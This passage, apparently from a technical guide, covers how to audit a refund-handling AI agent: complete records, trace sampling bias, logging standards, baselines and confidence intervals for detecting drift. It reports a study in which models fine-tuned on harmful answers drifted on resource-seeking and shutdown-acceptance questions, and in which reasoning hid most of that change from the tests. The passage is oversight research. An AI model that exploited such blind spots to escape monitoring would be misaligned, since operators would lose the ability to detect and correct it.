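Fixed rules determined whether each record could be used to answer each of the eight families of questions, which gave 512 correct labels. Only the eight intact cases were acceptable.

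| Rule for accepting a record | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 of 64 | 48 |
| A record with a valid format exists | 56 of 64 | 48 |
| A ledger-type record exists | 40 of 64 | 32 |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| The format's own validator passes | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| A scorer checks each question separately | 8 of 64 | 0 |

The first three rules accepted every record that lacked delegation evidence, lacked policy evidence or had conflicting identities. The question-by-question scorer never accepted a bad record, but it was conservative and labeled only 56% of questions correctly. It was right on 25% of the questions about what the agent had requested, what it was allowed to do and what it did.

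These rates depend on the mix of damage Solozobov chose, so they don't estimate how often real records fail. A rule that accepted everything would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases. For each type of damage, the first three rules accepted either all eight formats or none, so the 64 cases provide little more information than eight would. The question-by-question scorer and a strict checklist both accepted exactly the right cases, so the results don't show that the scorer is better. They do support the narrower conclusion that a reviewer who asks only whether the refund shop has traces could overlook the missing approval amounts.

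### Showing that nothing is missing

Even if every record the shop hands over is perfect, the worst runs could be missing. The shop can use numbering, markers and outside records to show that no runs are missing.

**Sequence numbers** reveal missing records. The shop's ticket system should number each run before the agent starts, so that if a run crashes before writing anything, the traces will skip its number. Numbering the steps within a run reveals lost steps in the same way.

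**Start and end markers** reveal losses that leave no gap in the numbering. If steps 9 and 10 of the refund run disappeared, steps 1 to 8 would still look complete, but the missing end marker would show that the run crashed or that part of the record was lost. The end marker also gives the number of events, which the reviewer can compare with the number received. For the same reason, the ticket system should report the last run number it issued each week.

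Phases need markers too. Nian and colleagues note that their coverage measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit entry and exit markers but consider the problem unsolved. The refund agent's software could log an entry such as "approval not required: $85" for each small refund, so that a missing approval entry always means a fault.

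**Reconciliation** compares the traces with records that the agent's software does not produce. For the refund agent, the obvious choice is the payment provider's ledger, preferably sent directly to the reviewer. Here is an invented week:

| Comparison of payments | Number |
|---|---|
| In both the ledger and the traces, with the same amount | 3,098 |
| In the ledger only | 6 |
| In the traces only | 2 |

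The ledger has 3,104 payments and the traces have 3,100. Matching payments one by one finds eight discrepancies, although the totals differ by only four. Two payments appear only in the traces and may be refunds that customers never received. The other six appear only in the ledger, with no record of why the agent made them.

The reviewer can also work out how much the six could change the failure rate. Suppose they belong to six cases missing from the shop's list of 4,000, which has an estimated 160 failures. If all six failed, the rate would be 166 out of 4,006, or 4.1% instead of 4.0%. The gap needs an explanation, but six cases are too few to conceal a large rise in the failure rate.

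The shop can find missing refusals by matching its traces to the incoming requests in its chat and e-mail systems. A payment ledger will not show them, because a refusal moves no money. None of these checks can stop somebody with full access from deleting a run and renumbering the rest, so the traces also need protection against later changes.

### How trace sampling distorts a rate

Many operators delete most of their traces to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two ways to choose which to keep. Head sampling selects traces near the start of a run, for instance by keeping a random 5%. Tail sampling selects them once most or all of the trace is available, so it can favour runs with errors or long delays. A typical configuration in OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* keeps every trace with an error, every trace longer than five seconds, and a share of the rest.

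Tail sampling is useful for engineers, but it makes the stored traces unrepresentative. If the refund shop keeps every run with a tool error or a long delay, and a random 10% of the others, errors and delays will be more common in the stored traces than across all runs.

| Runs in one week (invented) | Runs | Failures | Runs kept | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error or long delay | 400 | 40 | 400 | 40 |
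| All others | 3,600 | 120 | 360 | 12 |
| Total | 4,000 | 160 | 760 | 52 |

The failure rate among the stored traces is 52 out of 760, or 6.8%, but the true rate is 4.0%. The shop has also lost the traces of 108 wrong decisions. A refund that breaks the policy usually causes no software error, so a rule that keeps traces with errors does not ensure that the refund's trace is kept.

The distortion also changes over time. If engineers speed up the payment tool, only 200 runs might meet the first condition the next week, 20 of them failures. The agent still makes 160 wrong decisions, so the other 3,800 runs contain 140. The shop now stores 580 traces with 34 failures, and the measured failure rate falls to 5.9% only because the payment tool is faster.

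As with a stratified sample, weights can correct the estimate, giving a first-week total of 40 + 12 × 10 = 160. Some tools, such as Honeycomb, adjust for the sample rate automatically when querying sampled data. But weighting can't recover a deleted run when a customer disputes the decision.

The refund agent doesn't need trace sampling. OpenTelemetry suggests avoiding it at tens of small traces per second or fewer, and the agent starts a run about every two and a half minutes. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against it for language-model and agent calls in general. The shop should keep every trace and draw its weekly sample of 400 cases from the ticket system's list of closed cases. If a selected case's trace is missing, the shop will notice because nobody can grade the case.

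### Standards for agent records

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI give shared names to many of the fields in the first table, so different tools can read the same trace. They cover the agent's version, the model requested, the model that produced the response, temperature and seed. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls and an event for evaluation results, which can include a grade.

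An operator who accepts the defaults will still record too little. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in. The first two may contain sensitive information, and tool definitions can be large. With the defaults, the refund shop would know which model answered and how many tokens it used, but not what the customer asked for. Before a reorganisation in June 2026, the field list for an agent run also lacked entries for the prompt version, reasoning settings, policy version and approvals. TinyFish similarly criticises the conventions for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it. The shop can add these fields under its own names.

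The conventions are also unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported their move to a separate repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that they were still marked as in development on 21 August, with no official release from the new repository. Field names can therefore change. Version 1.37, for example, replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the old name would miss every run recorded under the new one. The shop should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

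A formal international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached its final draft by June. StandICT.eu lists it at that stage, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows a final draft of the German version.

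A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is less advanced, having reached public enquiry in spring 2026. Smith links both documents to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Until the standards are final, the shop should give the reviewer its own dated list of required fields, stating which rule or figure each field supports.

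## Setting a baseline and finding the smallest change it can reveal

With complete records and a graded sample from each week, the refund shop can calculate how often the agent failed just after approval. To use that rate as a baseline, the shop has to tie it to one version of the agent and one stated period, then work out the smallest later change it could reveal.

### Measuring the baseline

The shop freezes the agent's configuration, chooses a period, checks that the failure rate was stable, computes the figures, records what it left out, and then has a responsible manager sign and date the result.

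Freezing the configuration means nobody changes the model, prompt, tools, reasoning settings, refund policy, approval limit or grading rules during the baseline period. A vendor can still update a hosted model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The shop should request a dated model version if the vendor offers one, and compare it with the version in each trace. If somebody changes the prompt in week five anyway, the shop has two four-week baselines for two different agents.

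The baseline period should consist of whole weeks, because weekend requests may differ from weekday ones. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks for measures such as tool choice and completed tasks, which telemetry can supply for every run. The refund shop needs longer because people grade only 400 cases a week. Four weeks would give it about 64 failures, and eight weeks gave it 128.

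An eight-week baseline still can't cover a yearly cycle. The agent fails on about 13% of large refunds and 3% of small ones, and large refunds normally make up a tenth of cases. If their share doubles to a fifth before Christmas, the overall failure rate rises from 4.0% to 5.0%, even though the agent handles each kind of refund as well as before. The baseline should therefore include separate failure rates for large and small refunds.

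The shop can use statistical process control for the stability check, as hospitals do to tell ordinary variation from real change. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* advises teams to freeze a baseline only if the baseline period shows no sign of unusual change. The refund agent's eight weekly samples contained 14, 19, 15, 12, 18, 17, 13 and 20 failures. With an average of 16, nearly all weekly counts would fall between 5 and 27 by chance alone, so these counts look stable.

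However, eight points are fewer than the minimum of 20 that NHS Education for Scotland asks for before a team calculates limits for its most common chart, which estimates the normal spread from the data. The shop can calculate the spread from its sample size instead, but it could still miss a slow trend. If the failure rate rose by 0.1 point a week, the second four weeks would have only about six more failures than the first four.

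Exclusions can move the baseline in either direction. Suppose a payment fault in week three had caused 25 extra failures, raising the baseline from 4.0% to 4.8%. A later rate of 6.0% would then look like a rise of 1.2 points instead of 2.0, so an operator who wants later weeks to look good has a reason to leave the bad week in. AWS's *Using CloudWatch outlier detection* explains how customers can exclude deployments and other unusual events from the data that train its monitoring model. For audit evidence, the shop should write its exclusion rule before grading begins and report the rate with and without any excluded week.

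The signed record could look like this.

| Baseline record 1 (invented) | |
|---|---|
| Period | 2 March to 26 April 2026 |
| Configuration | Agent 2.3, prompt 14, policy 3, temperature 0, medium reasoning |
| Failure definition | Version 1 |
| Cases handled and graded | 32,000 and 3,200 (400 random cases a week) |
| Failures | 128 (4.0%) |
| Large refunds | 42 failures in 320 graded cases |
| Small refunds | 86 failures in 2,880 graded cases |
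| Large payments without approval | None in 32,000 cases |
| Weeks left out | None |
| Smallest rise it can reveal | 2.9 points in one week, 1.7 points in four weeks |
| Signed | Head of customer service, 4 May 2026 |

The date shows that the shop chose the period before it saw any later results. Without that date, the shop could look back in December, pick the worst eight weeks of the year as its baseline, and report that the agent had improved.

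### The null test

Two measurements of the same agent rarely agree exactly. A null test measures how much they tend to differ by comparing two samples from the same unchanged system. The true difference is zero, so any difference between the samples is noise.

The refund shop can run a null test by drawing two random samples of 400 cases from the same week and mixing them so that graders don't know which sample a case belongs to. At a failure rate of 4%, the samples' failure rates should differ by no more than about 2.7 percentage points 95% of the time. For example, one sample could easily contain 12 failures and the other 20. If repeated null tests show larger differences much more often than one time in 20, the shop has a fault in its sampling, grading or arithmetic.

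This test doesn't measure how much the agent varies when it handles the same request again. The shop can measure that by rerunning old cases in a test copy of the system that makes no real payments.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured this kind of variation in two unchanged models by sending each prompt 20 or 30 times. The models were gpt-4o-mini, hosted by OpenAI, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, run on a local machine. The table shows the number of different answers as a share of all runs.

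| Test | gpt-4o-mini | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 24% | 9% |
| Slightly reworded prompts, temperature 0 | 57% | 27% |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 99% | 99% |

At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, 30 runs of a prompt would give about seven different answers from gpt-4o-mini and three from Llama. Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it is noise, because the models did not change.

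The shop can't use these percentages to estimate how often an agent's decisions vary. Nicholson compared only the words of the answers, so a harmless rephrasing counts as a new answer. Her other measure, the overlap in words, would hardly change if "approved" became "refused". Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and neither used tools.

Agents with tools also vary in whether they succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of six coding-agent configurations, reports that an unchanged agent's success rate had a standard deviation, or typical spread between runs, of 0.7 to 1.8 points. The researchers ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

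An agent's result on a single task varies far more between runs than its average success rate does. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) describes a web agent whose result changed on 12–14% of 224 tasks when researchers reran it. Some tasks went from failure to success and others from success to failure, so the overall success rate typically changed by only about 2.4 points. Some of the difference may have come from changes in the agent's environment between runs. A reviewer who reruns the agent on one disputed refund and gets a different decision therefore has little evidence of drift.

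### Minimum detectable drift

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest real change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It depends on the standard error, which is how much two measured rates typically differ by chance.

A two-sided test at the 5% level flags a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the real change were exactly that size, the test would miss it about half the time. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains the remedy, which is to assume a real change large enough for 80% of measurements to exceed the threshold. This adds 0.84 standard errors, so the minimum detectable drift is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

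For a failure rate *p*, the calculation is:

**minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/baseline cases + 1/later cases)]**

With the refund agent's 3,200 baseline cases and 400 cases from one later week, the standard error is 1.04 points and the minimum detectable drift is 2.9 points. Using four later weeks instead provides 1,600 cases and lowers the minimum detectable drift to 1.7 points. Both minimums assume that the failure rate stays at 4%. They are somewhat too low, especially for a single week, because a higher failure rate would also increase the standard error.

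Some published shortcuts do not suit rare failures. A World Bank blog replaces 2.8 × √[p(1 − p)] with 1.4, which is reasonable for outcomes that occur 30–70% of the time. For the refund agent, it would give 7.4 points for one week, more than twice the correct figure.

The next table shows what the shop would gain by grading for longer.

| Later period | Four-week baseline | Eight-week baseline | Sixteen-week baseline |
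|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.1 points | 2.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1.9 points | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Thirteen weeks | 1.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |

A longer baseline hardly helps to detect a change in a single week, because most of the noise comes from that week's 400 cases. Over longer periods, the size of the baseline becomes the main limit. Even if people graded an unlimited number of later cases, a baseline of 3,200 cases could not reliably reveal a rise of less than about 1 point.

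A rise of 1 point would take the agent from 4% to its acceptable limit of 5%. To detect such a rise within a quarter, the shop needs about 6,400 baseline cases, which it could get by grading 800 a week during the eight baseline weeks. If it keeps the baseline traces, it could also draw and grade more of the original 32,000 cases later under the same rules.

The 80% rate is a convention, and an operator who would rather grade more cases than miss drift can choose a higher one. The shop would detect a rise of 3.4 points in one week 90% of the time and a rise of 3.8 points 95% of the time, according to Kaplan's conversion factors. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as much data. In an example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, with a typical spread of 1.5 points between runs, researchers need about 9 runs of each agent to detect an improvement of 2 points and 36 runs to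 detect 1 point.

Managers can misread the 2.9 points in two ways. They may dismiss a measured rise of 2.5 points as too small to count, although the test flags a difference at about 2.0 points. Or they may take the lack of a flag as proof that nothing changed. If the agent's true failure rate had risen from 4% to 6%, the test would flag the rise in a single week's sample only about half the time. To show that any change is small enough to ignore, the shop needs an equivalence test instead.

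The later week, with 24 failures, had a measured rise of 2.0 points. This is almost exactly the smallest detectable change, so the result needs a properly calculated interval.

### Kaplan's tests with known amounts of drift

Kaplan applied the null test and the minimum detectable drift to two small open models after deliberately changing their behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers directly. Kaplan gave copies of both models further training (fine-tuning) on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across the copies, so Kaplan knew how much harmful training each had received.

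The copies then answered questions on three topics. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. Another 30, also in six wordings, tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. The last 35 were harmful requests that it should refuse. A separate language model graded the answers.

For the null test, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On the resource-seeking questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. It also excluded zero in one comparison on accepting modification and in none on harmful requests.

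The minimum detectable drift varied widely between comparisons.

| Questions | Model | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-seeking | Qwen, reasoning on | About 3 points |
| Resource-seeking | Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8 points |
| Resource-seeking | Llama | 8–11 points |
| Harmful requests | Both | 11–23 points |

Qwen with reasoning on gave the desired answer to about 95% of the resource-seeking questions, so its results varied little. The harmful-request test had few questions and no alternative wordings, so for some comparisons the refusal rate could fall by 20 percentage points and the result could still be "no drift detected".

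Different wordings of the same question also provided less information than separate questions, because their answers tended to agree. This made the variance up to three times as large as it would have been if every answer were independent. The refund shop would have a similar problem if many of its cases came from the same few customers. If that doubled the variance, the minimum detectable drift for one week would rise from 2.9 to 4.1 points.

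The unmodified Qwen model's scores also differed between server instances by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could reliably detect. One 2.8-point difference shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so some of it may have come from how the grading model handled unclear answers. Either way, the refund shop should treat a new model host as a configuration change and check it against the baseline.

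Kaplan's most important result for setting a baseline concerns reasoning settings. The next table shows how much less often Qwen gave the desired answer to resource-seeking questions than a copy trained only on correct medical advice did.

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
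| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

Kaplan detected no drift with reasoning on until harmful answers made up 90% of the training set, but the same trained models had clearly changed at much lower percentages when reasoning was off. In a separate experiment with 75% harmful answers, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the fall from 20.9 to 4.7 points. An operator who measures a baseline with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could expose a change that the baseline tests had missed. The refund agent's baseline applies only to medium reasoning.

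These models answered test questions in a chat, with no tools or real customers, and they drifted because they were deliberately trained on harmful advice. Kaplan did not test vendor updates or closed models. The figures therefore don't show how much production agents drift in use, or how small a change an operator could detect. Operators can still adopt the study's practice of reporting a null test and a detection limit with every drift result.

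Kaplan also argues that a judge model's errors cancel out when the same judge grades the system before and after a change, but Fiedler's biology results show that operators can't assume this.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline always uses the same period, such as the eight weeks after approval, while a rolling baseline uses the most recent period, such as the previous four weeks.

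AWS recommends rolling baselines, updated weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. It reasons that normal behaviour changes as people use an agent, so a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. This is sensible for measures such as daily case numbers or tool choice, which can change harmlessly, but less convincing for a failure rate. If the refund agent breaks the policy more often than it did at approval, the shop should see an alarm every day until somebody fixes it.

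The main danger of a rolling baseline is that it moves with slow drift. Suppose the refund agent's failure rate starts at 4.0% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week.

| Week | True failure rate | Rise since the fixed baseline | Rise above the previous four-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 1.0 point | 0.25 points |
| 20 | 6.0% | 2.0 points | 0.25 points |
| 30 | 7.0% | 3.0 points | 0.25 points |
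| 52 | 9.2% | 5.2 points | 0.25 points |

After a year, the agent makes 368 wrong decisions a week instead of 160, but no week is much worse than the four before it. When one week is compared with the previous four, the minimum detectable drift is about 3.1 percentage points, twelve times the actual rise between them. A test against this rolling baseline would flag fewer than 6% of weeks, compared with 5% if the agent had not drifted. By week 20, comparing the latest four weeks with the fixed baseline would have about an 80% chance of detecting the drift.

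A longer rolling window reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. When a rate rises steadily, the gap between this week and the average of the previous *k* weeks is the weekly rise × (*k* + 1)/2. At a rise of 0.1 points a week, the gap would be 0.7 points with a 13-week window and 1.35 points with a 26-week window.

Rolling baselines also absorb sudden changes that persist. If a faulty prompt raises the failure rate from 4% to 8% overnight, the four-week comparison shows a rise of 4 points in the first week and 3 points in the second. By the fifth week it shows none, even though the agent still fails twice as often as it did before the change.

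Automatic monitoring tools involve the same trade-off. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* lets customers choose how quickly the monitoring model adapts, and warns that faster adaptation makes it more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. An AWS blog post says the model trains on at most two weeks of data, far too little to reveal a change that develops over a year.

Two rolling windows help only with faster drift. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that compares each run with the last 7 days, and the last 7 days with the last 30. The second comparison triggers a warning when the alert rate rises by 10 points. If traffic is even, the midpoints of the 7-day and 30-day windows are 11.5 days apart, so a steady rise of less than about 6 points a week would never trigger the warning.

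A fixed baseline can hide a decline that follows an improvement. Suppose a new prompt cuts the refund agent's failure rate from 4% to 2%, and a later tool change pushes it back to 4%. Measured against a fixed baseline set at approval, the agent appears unchanged, although its failure rate has just doubled. A rolling baseline would show a rise of 2 percentage points.

Engineers in other fields use both fixed and moving baselines. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a system that detects attacks on quantum key distribution, which uses light to share encryption keys. The system uses both baselines because harmless slow drift makes the fixed comparison less sensitive, while an attacker who acts slowly enough can escape the moving one.

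The refund shop should keep both baselines for as long as the agent is in service. The fixed baseline supports the shop's claim to the reviewer that the agent still works as it did at approval, and the rolling one helps staff notice recent changes. Both comparisons use the same graded cases, so the second needs no extra grading, but it adds another chance of a false alarm. An operator with no claim to prove could use only a rolling baseline. A fixed baseline is enough for a pilot lasting a few weeks.

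### When to replace a fixed baseline

Eventually the agent will change so much that its first baseline no longer describes how it normally works. The shop then needs a new baseline, but if it can set new ones freely, it can hide any decline.

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) advises hospital teams to recalculate a chart's limits only if they find a statistically significant change, can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and have seen the change last for enough data points. *The SPC advantage*, from HFMA, a professional body for healthcare finance staff, suggests at least 12 points, which would be 12 weeks for the refund agent.

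The NHS guide uses dice to show what happens when people ignore the rule. In its example, an ordinary die is rolled 15 times, then 12 more times with 20 added to each score, as if a new treatment had greatly improved results. A die showing only 4, 5 and 6 is then rolled with 10 added to each score, as if results had got worse again. Someone who never recalculated the limits would miss this decline, because the last scores are still far above the original ones. Someone who recalculated after only four of the improved scores would get limits that were too narrow, and the chart would flag three later scores as unusual although nothing had changed.

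These rules are for teams trying to improve a process, and they allow new limits after a lasting decline as well as an improvement. Allowing them after a decline is too lenient for audit evidence. If a known fault raises the refund agent's failure rate to 7% and the rate stays there for 12 weeks, the agent still doesn't work as it did at approval.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule for new model versions. The operator suspends the agent, discards the baseline, clears the stored production data used for monitoring, and validates a new baseline before returning the agent to service. This makes sense for the paper's monitor, which compares numerical representations of an agent's reasoning, because a new model can change those representations so much that the comparison becomes meaningless. A policy breach means the same thing under any model, so the refund shop should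 keep its old failure rate and judge the new version against it.

The shop could adopt the following rules.

| Event | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Planned change to the model, prompt, tools or reasoning setting | Compares the new version with the current baseline while measuring a new one |
| New refund policy or failure definition | Grades one week under both versions, then starts a new baseline |
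| Lasting improvement with a known cause | Sets a new baseline after 12 weeks |
| Rise in failures with no known cause | Keeps the baseline and investigates |
| Rise in failures with a known cause | Keeps the baseline unless the manager who approved the agent accepts the new level in writing |
| Holiday peak | Keeps the baseline and compares large and small refunds separately |

The manager who approved the agent should also approve each new baseline, because the team that runs the agent benefits from an easier comparison. The approval should state the reason, the date, and the old and new rates. These rules will be harder to follow when models are updated often. Attendees at the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to adapt their monitoring to vendors' rapid releases. If a new model arrives every three months, the shop will spend eight of every thirteen weeks measuring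 a new baseline, with only the old one to rely on in the meantime.

The refund shop should mark an old baseline as replaced but never edit or delete it. Security teams already do something similar with system settings. A NIST control reproduced by Open Security Architecture calls for new baseline configurations as systems change, and one of its enhancements has organisations keep a set number of previous versions. The shop needs to keep the measured results and their underlying records as well as the settings.

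The shop also needs to keep comparing the agent with its first baseline. Suppose the shop updates the model five times, and each update raises the failure rate by 0.8 points. The smallest change that a comparison of two eight-week periods can reliably reveal is about 1.4 points, so each new version could pass a comparison with the one before it. After the fifth update, the failure rate would be 8.0%, twice what it was when the shop first approved the agent.

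## Putting confidence intervals on rolling windows

Once the refund shop has a baseline, it can compare it with a rolling window, a fixed-length period, such as the last four weeks, that moves forward as new data arrive. The failure rate in each window comes from a sample, so the shop has to report the rate's uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the basic methods for tests of language models, including error margins, comparisons between two scores and a correction for related questions. These methods need a few additions for live agents, because the windows overlap and the worst failures are rare.

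### What an interval means

In the later week, graders found 24 failures in 400 cases, or 6.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1% to 8.8%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people often misread a 95% confidence interval as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that particular interval. A Bayesian credible interval does give that probability, but it also requires an assumption about how likely each rate was beforehand. If the shop assumes all rates were equally likely, it gets almost the same range for this week.

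The interval accounts only for random variation, mainly from which 400 cases the program drew. It doesn't account for misgraded cases, judge errors or missing records. If graders missed a quarter of the failures, the interval would be just as narrow, but around the wrong rate.

### The Wilson interval

The simplest interval is the failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 3.7% to 8.3% for the later week. This formula works badly when failures are rare. If a sample contains no failures, the interval shrinks to zero width, which implies certainty that the agent never fails. In simulations of tests with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that these 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that the textbook rules for when the formula is safe are unreliable.

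The Wilson interval avoids these problems. For a failure rate *p* in *n* graded cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

**[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

For the later week, this is (0.0648 ± 0.0238) / 1.0096.

| Period (invented data) | Failures and cases | Failure rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 128 of 3,200 | 4.0% | 3.4% to 4.7% |
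| Later week | 24 of 400 | 6.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Four weeks at the later rate | 96 of 1,600 | 6.0% | 4.9% to 7.3% |

To show only that its failure rate is below the 5% limit, the shop can use a one-sided interval. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, explains that this uses the same formula with *z* = 1.645 and only one of the two limits. An ordinary week with 16 failures has an upper confidence limit of 5.9%, so one such week cannot support the claim. Four such weeks together have an upper confidence limit of 4.9%, which is just low enough to support it.

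### Comparing a window with the baseline

To test for drift, the shop needs the uncertainty of the difference between the two rates. It first assumes that nothing has changed and pools the two periods, which gives 152 failures in 3,600 cases, or 4.2%. It then divides the measured difference by its standard error:

**z = (0.060 − 0.040) / √[0.042 × 0.958 × (1/3,200 + 1/400)] ≈ 1.9**

The corresponding p-value is about 0.06. If the agent had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the agent is unchanged.

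The later week does not count as drift at the usual 5% threshold. One more failure would have lowered the p-value to about 0.035 and made the week count as drift, although the evidence would have been almost the same. The shop should therefore report the size of the difference and its confidence interval as well as the verdict.

Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by Newcombe that builds the interval for the change from the two Wilson intervals. The later week's interval extends 1.94 points below its rate, and the baseline's extends 0.74 points above. The margin below the measured difference is √(1.94² + 0.74²), or about 2.1 points. A similar calculation gives the upper margin, and the resulting interval runs from −0.1 to +4.8 points. The agent may be no worse than before, or its failure rate may have more than doubled. This range is too wide for the operations manager to conclude that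 the agent has got worse, or for the reviewer to conclude that it works as it did at approval.

Many people instead check whether the two separate intervals overlap, which they do here between 4.1% and 4.7%. Requiring no overlap is too strict because it adds the two margins, giving 2.7 points instead of 2.1. Both samples would have to be off by their full margins in opposite directions, which happens less often than either error alone. For the refund agent, the direct test detects a rise at 25 or more failures, but the intervals still overlap at 27, when the p-value is already about 0.01.

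Checking whether the baseline rate of 4.0% lies inside the later week's interval is the opposite mistake, because it treats the baseline as exact. The baseline rate lies just outside the interval, so this check suggests drift.

If the failure rate stays at 6.0% for four weeks, the result is much clearer. With 96 failures in 1,600 cases, *z* is about 3.1, the p-value is about 0.002, and the interval for the rise runs from 0.7 to 3.4 points. A reviewer might object that the shop started counting at a week it picked out because it looked bad. The conclusion holds without that week, since the next three weeks alone give 72 failures in 1,200 cases and a *z* of 2.8.

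These calculations suit live traffic, where each window contains different customers. If the shop also reruns a fixed set of saved cases on both versions of the agent, it can compare the results case by case. Miller recommends this because hard cases tend to be hard for both versions, and pairing them cancels much of the noise. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the cases halves the variance of the difference.

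### How long the window should be

A short window reacts quickly but is noisy, while a long window is more precise but mixes recent runs with old ones. The table compares two kinds of drift from a 4% baseline. In the first, the failure rate jumps to 8% and the shop checks it a week later. In the second, the rate rises to 5% and stays there until runs at the new rate fill the window. A *z* above 1.96 counts as drift, and the figures assume that each sample's failure rate equals the true rate.

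| Window (invented data) | Cases graded | 95% interval for a 4% rate | One week after a jump to 8% | Lasting rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 400 | 2.5% to 6.4% | 8.0%, z = 3.7 | 5.0%, z = 0.9 |
| Four weeks | 1,600 | 3.1% to 5.1% | 5.0%, z = 1.6 | 5.0%, z = 1.6 |
| Thirteen weeks | 5,200 | 3.5% to 4.6% | 4.3%, z = 0.7 | 5.0%, z = 2.1 |

The one-week window detects the jump at once. The thirteen-week window dilutes the jump to 4.3%, which looks like noise. However, it is the only one of the three windows likely to flag the smaller, lasting rise.

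A four-week rate of 5.0% could mean that the agent has been slightly worse for a month or that it has been twice as bad since Monday. The shop can tell the two apart only from the weekly counts, so it should publish them beside every rolling rate.

The refund shop could use a one-week window to catch sudden failures, a four-week window for its regular report and a thirteen-week window to detect slow change. It should write down these lengths, and what each is for, before the first comparison. Otherwise it could respond to a bad week by reporting only the thirteen-week figure.

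### Overlapping windows

When the shop updates a four-week rate every week, each update reuses three weeks of data from the previous one. Suppose one week with 24 failures falls among ordinary weeks with 16. The rolling rate will be 4.5% in four successive reports because all four include that week, and a reader might mistake them for four separate warnings.

Successive four-week windows share three weeks, so their rates have a correlation of 0.75. The change in the rate from one report to the next depends only on the week that enters the window and the week that leaves it. The rate can therefore fall because a bad week has dropped out, even if the newest week was worse than the one before.

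The shop can still plot the rolling rate to help staff see a trend. For evidence, it should use separate blocks, such as weeks 9 to 12 and weeks 13 to 16. Each report should give the window's dates, its weekly counts and the number of weeks it shares with the previous report. The shop should not compare the baseline with a window that includes baseline weeks, since it would then be comparing some cases with themselves.

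Even separate blocks aren't fully independent evidence, because the shop compares them all with the same baseline. If the baseline sample happened to contain too few failures, every later block will look worse than it should. For the refund agent, comparisons of two separate four-week blocks with the baseline have a correlation of about one third. Each additional check also adds a chance of a false alarm, even when the windows are spaced further apart.

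### Runs that resemble each other

The formulas so far treat every graded case as separate information. In practice, one customer's cases may tend to succeed or fail together, perhaps because the customer always buys the same product or writes unclear messages. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. With *m* runs per customer and a correlation of *ρ* between runs from the same customer:

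**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

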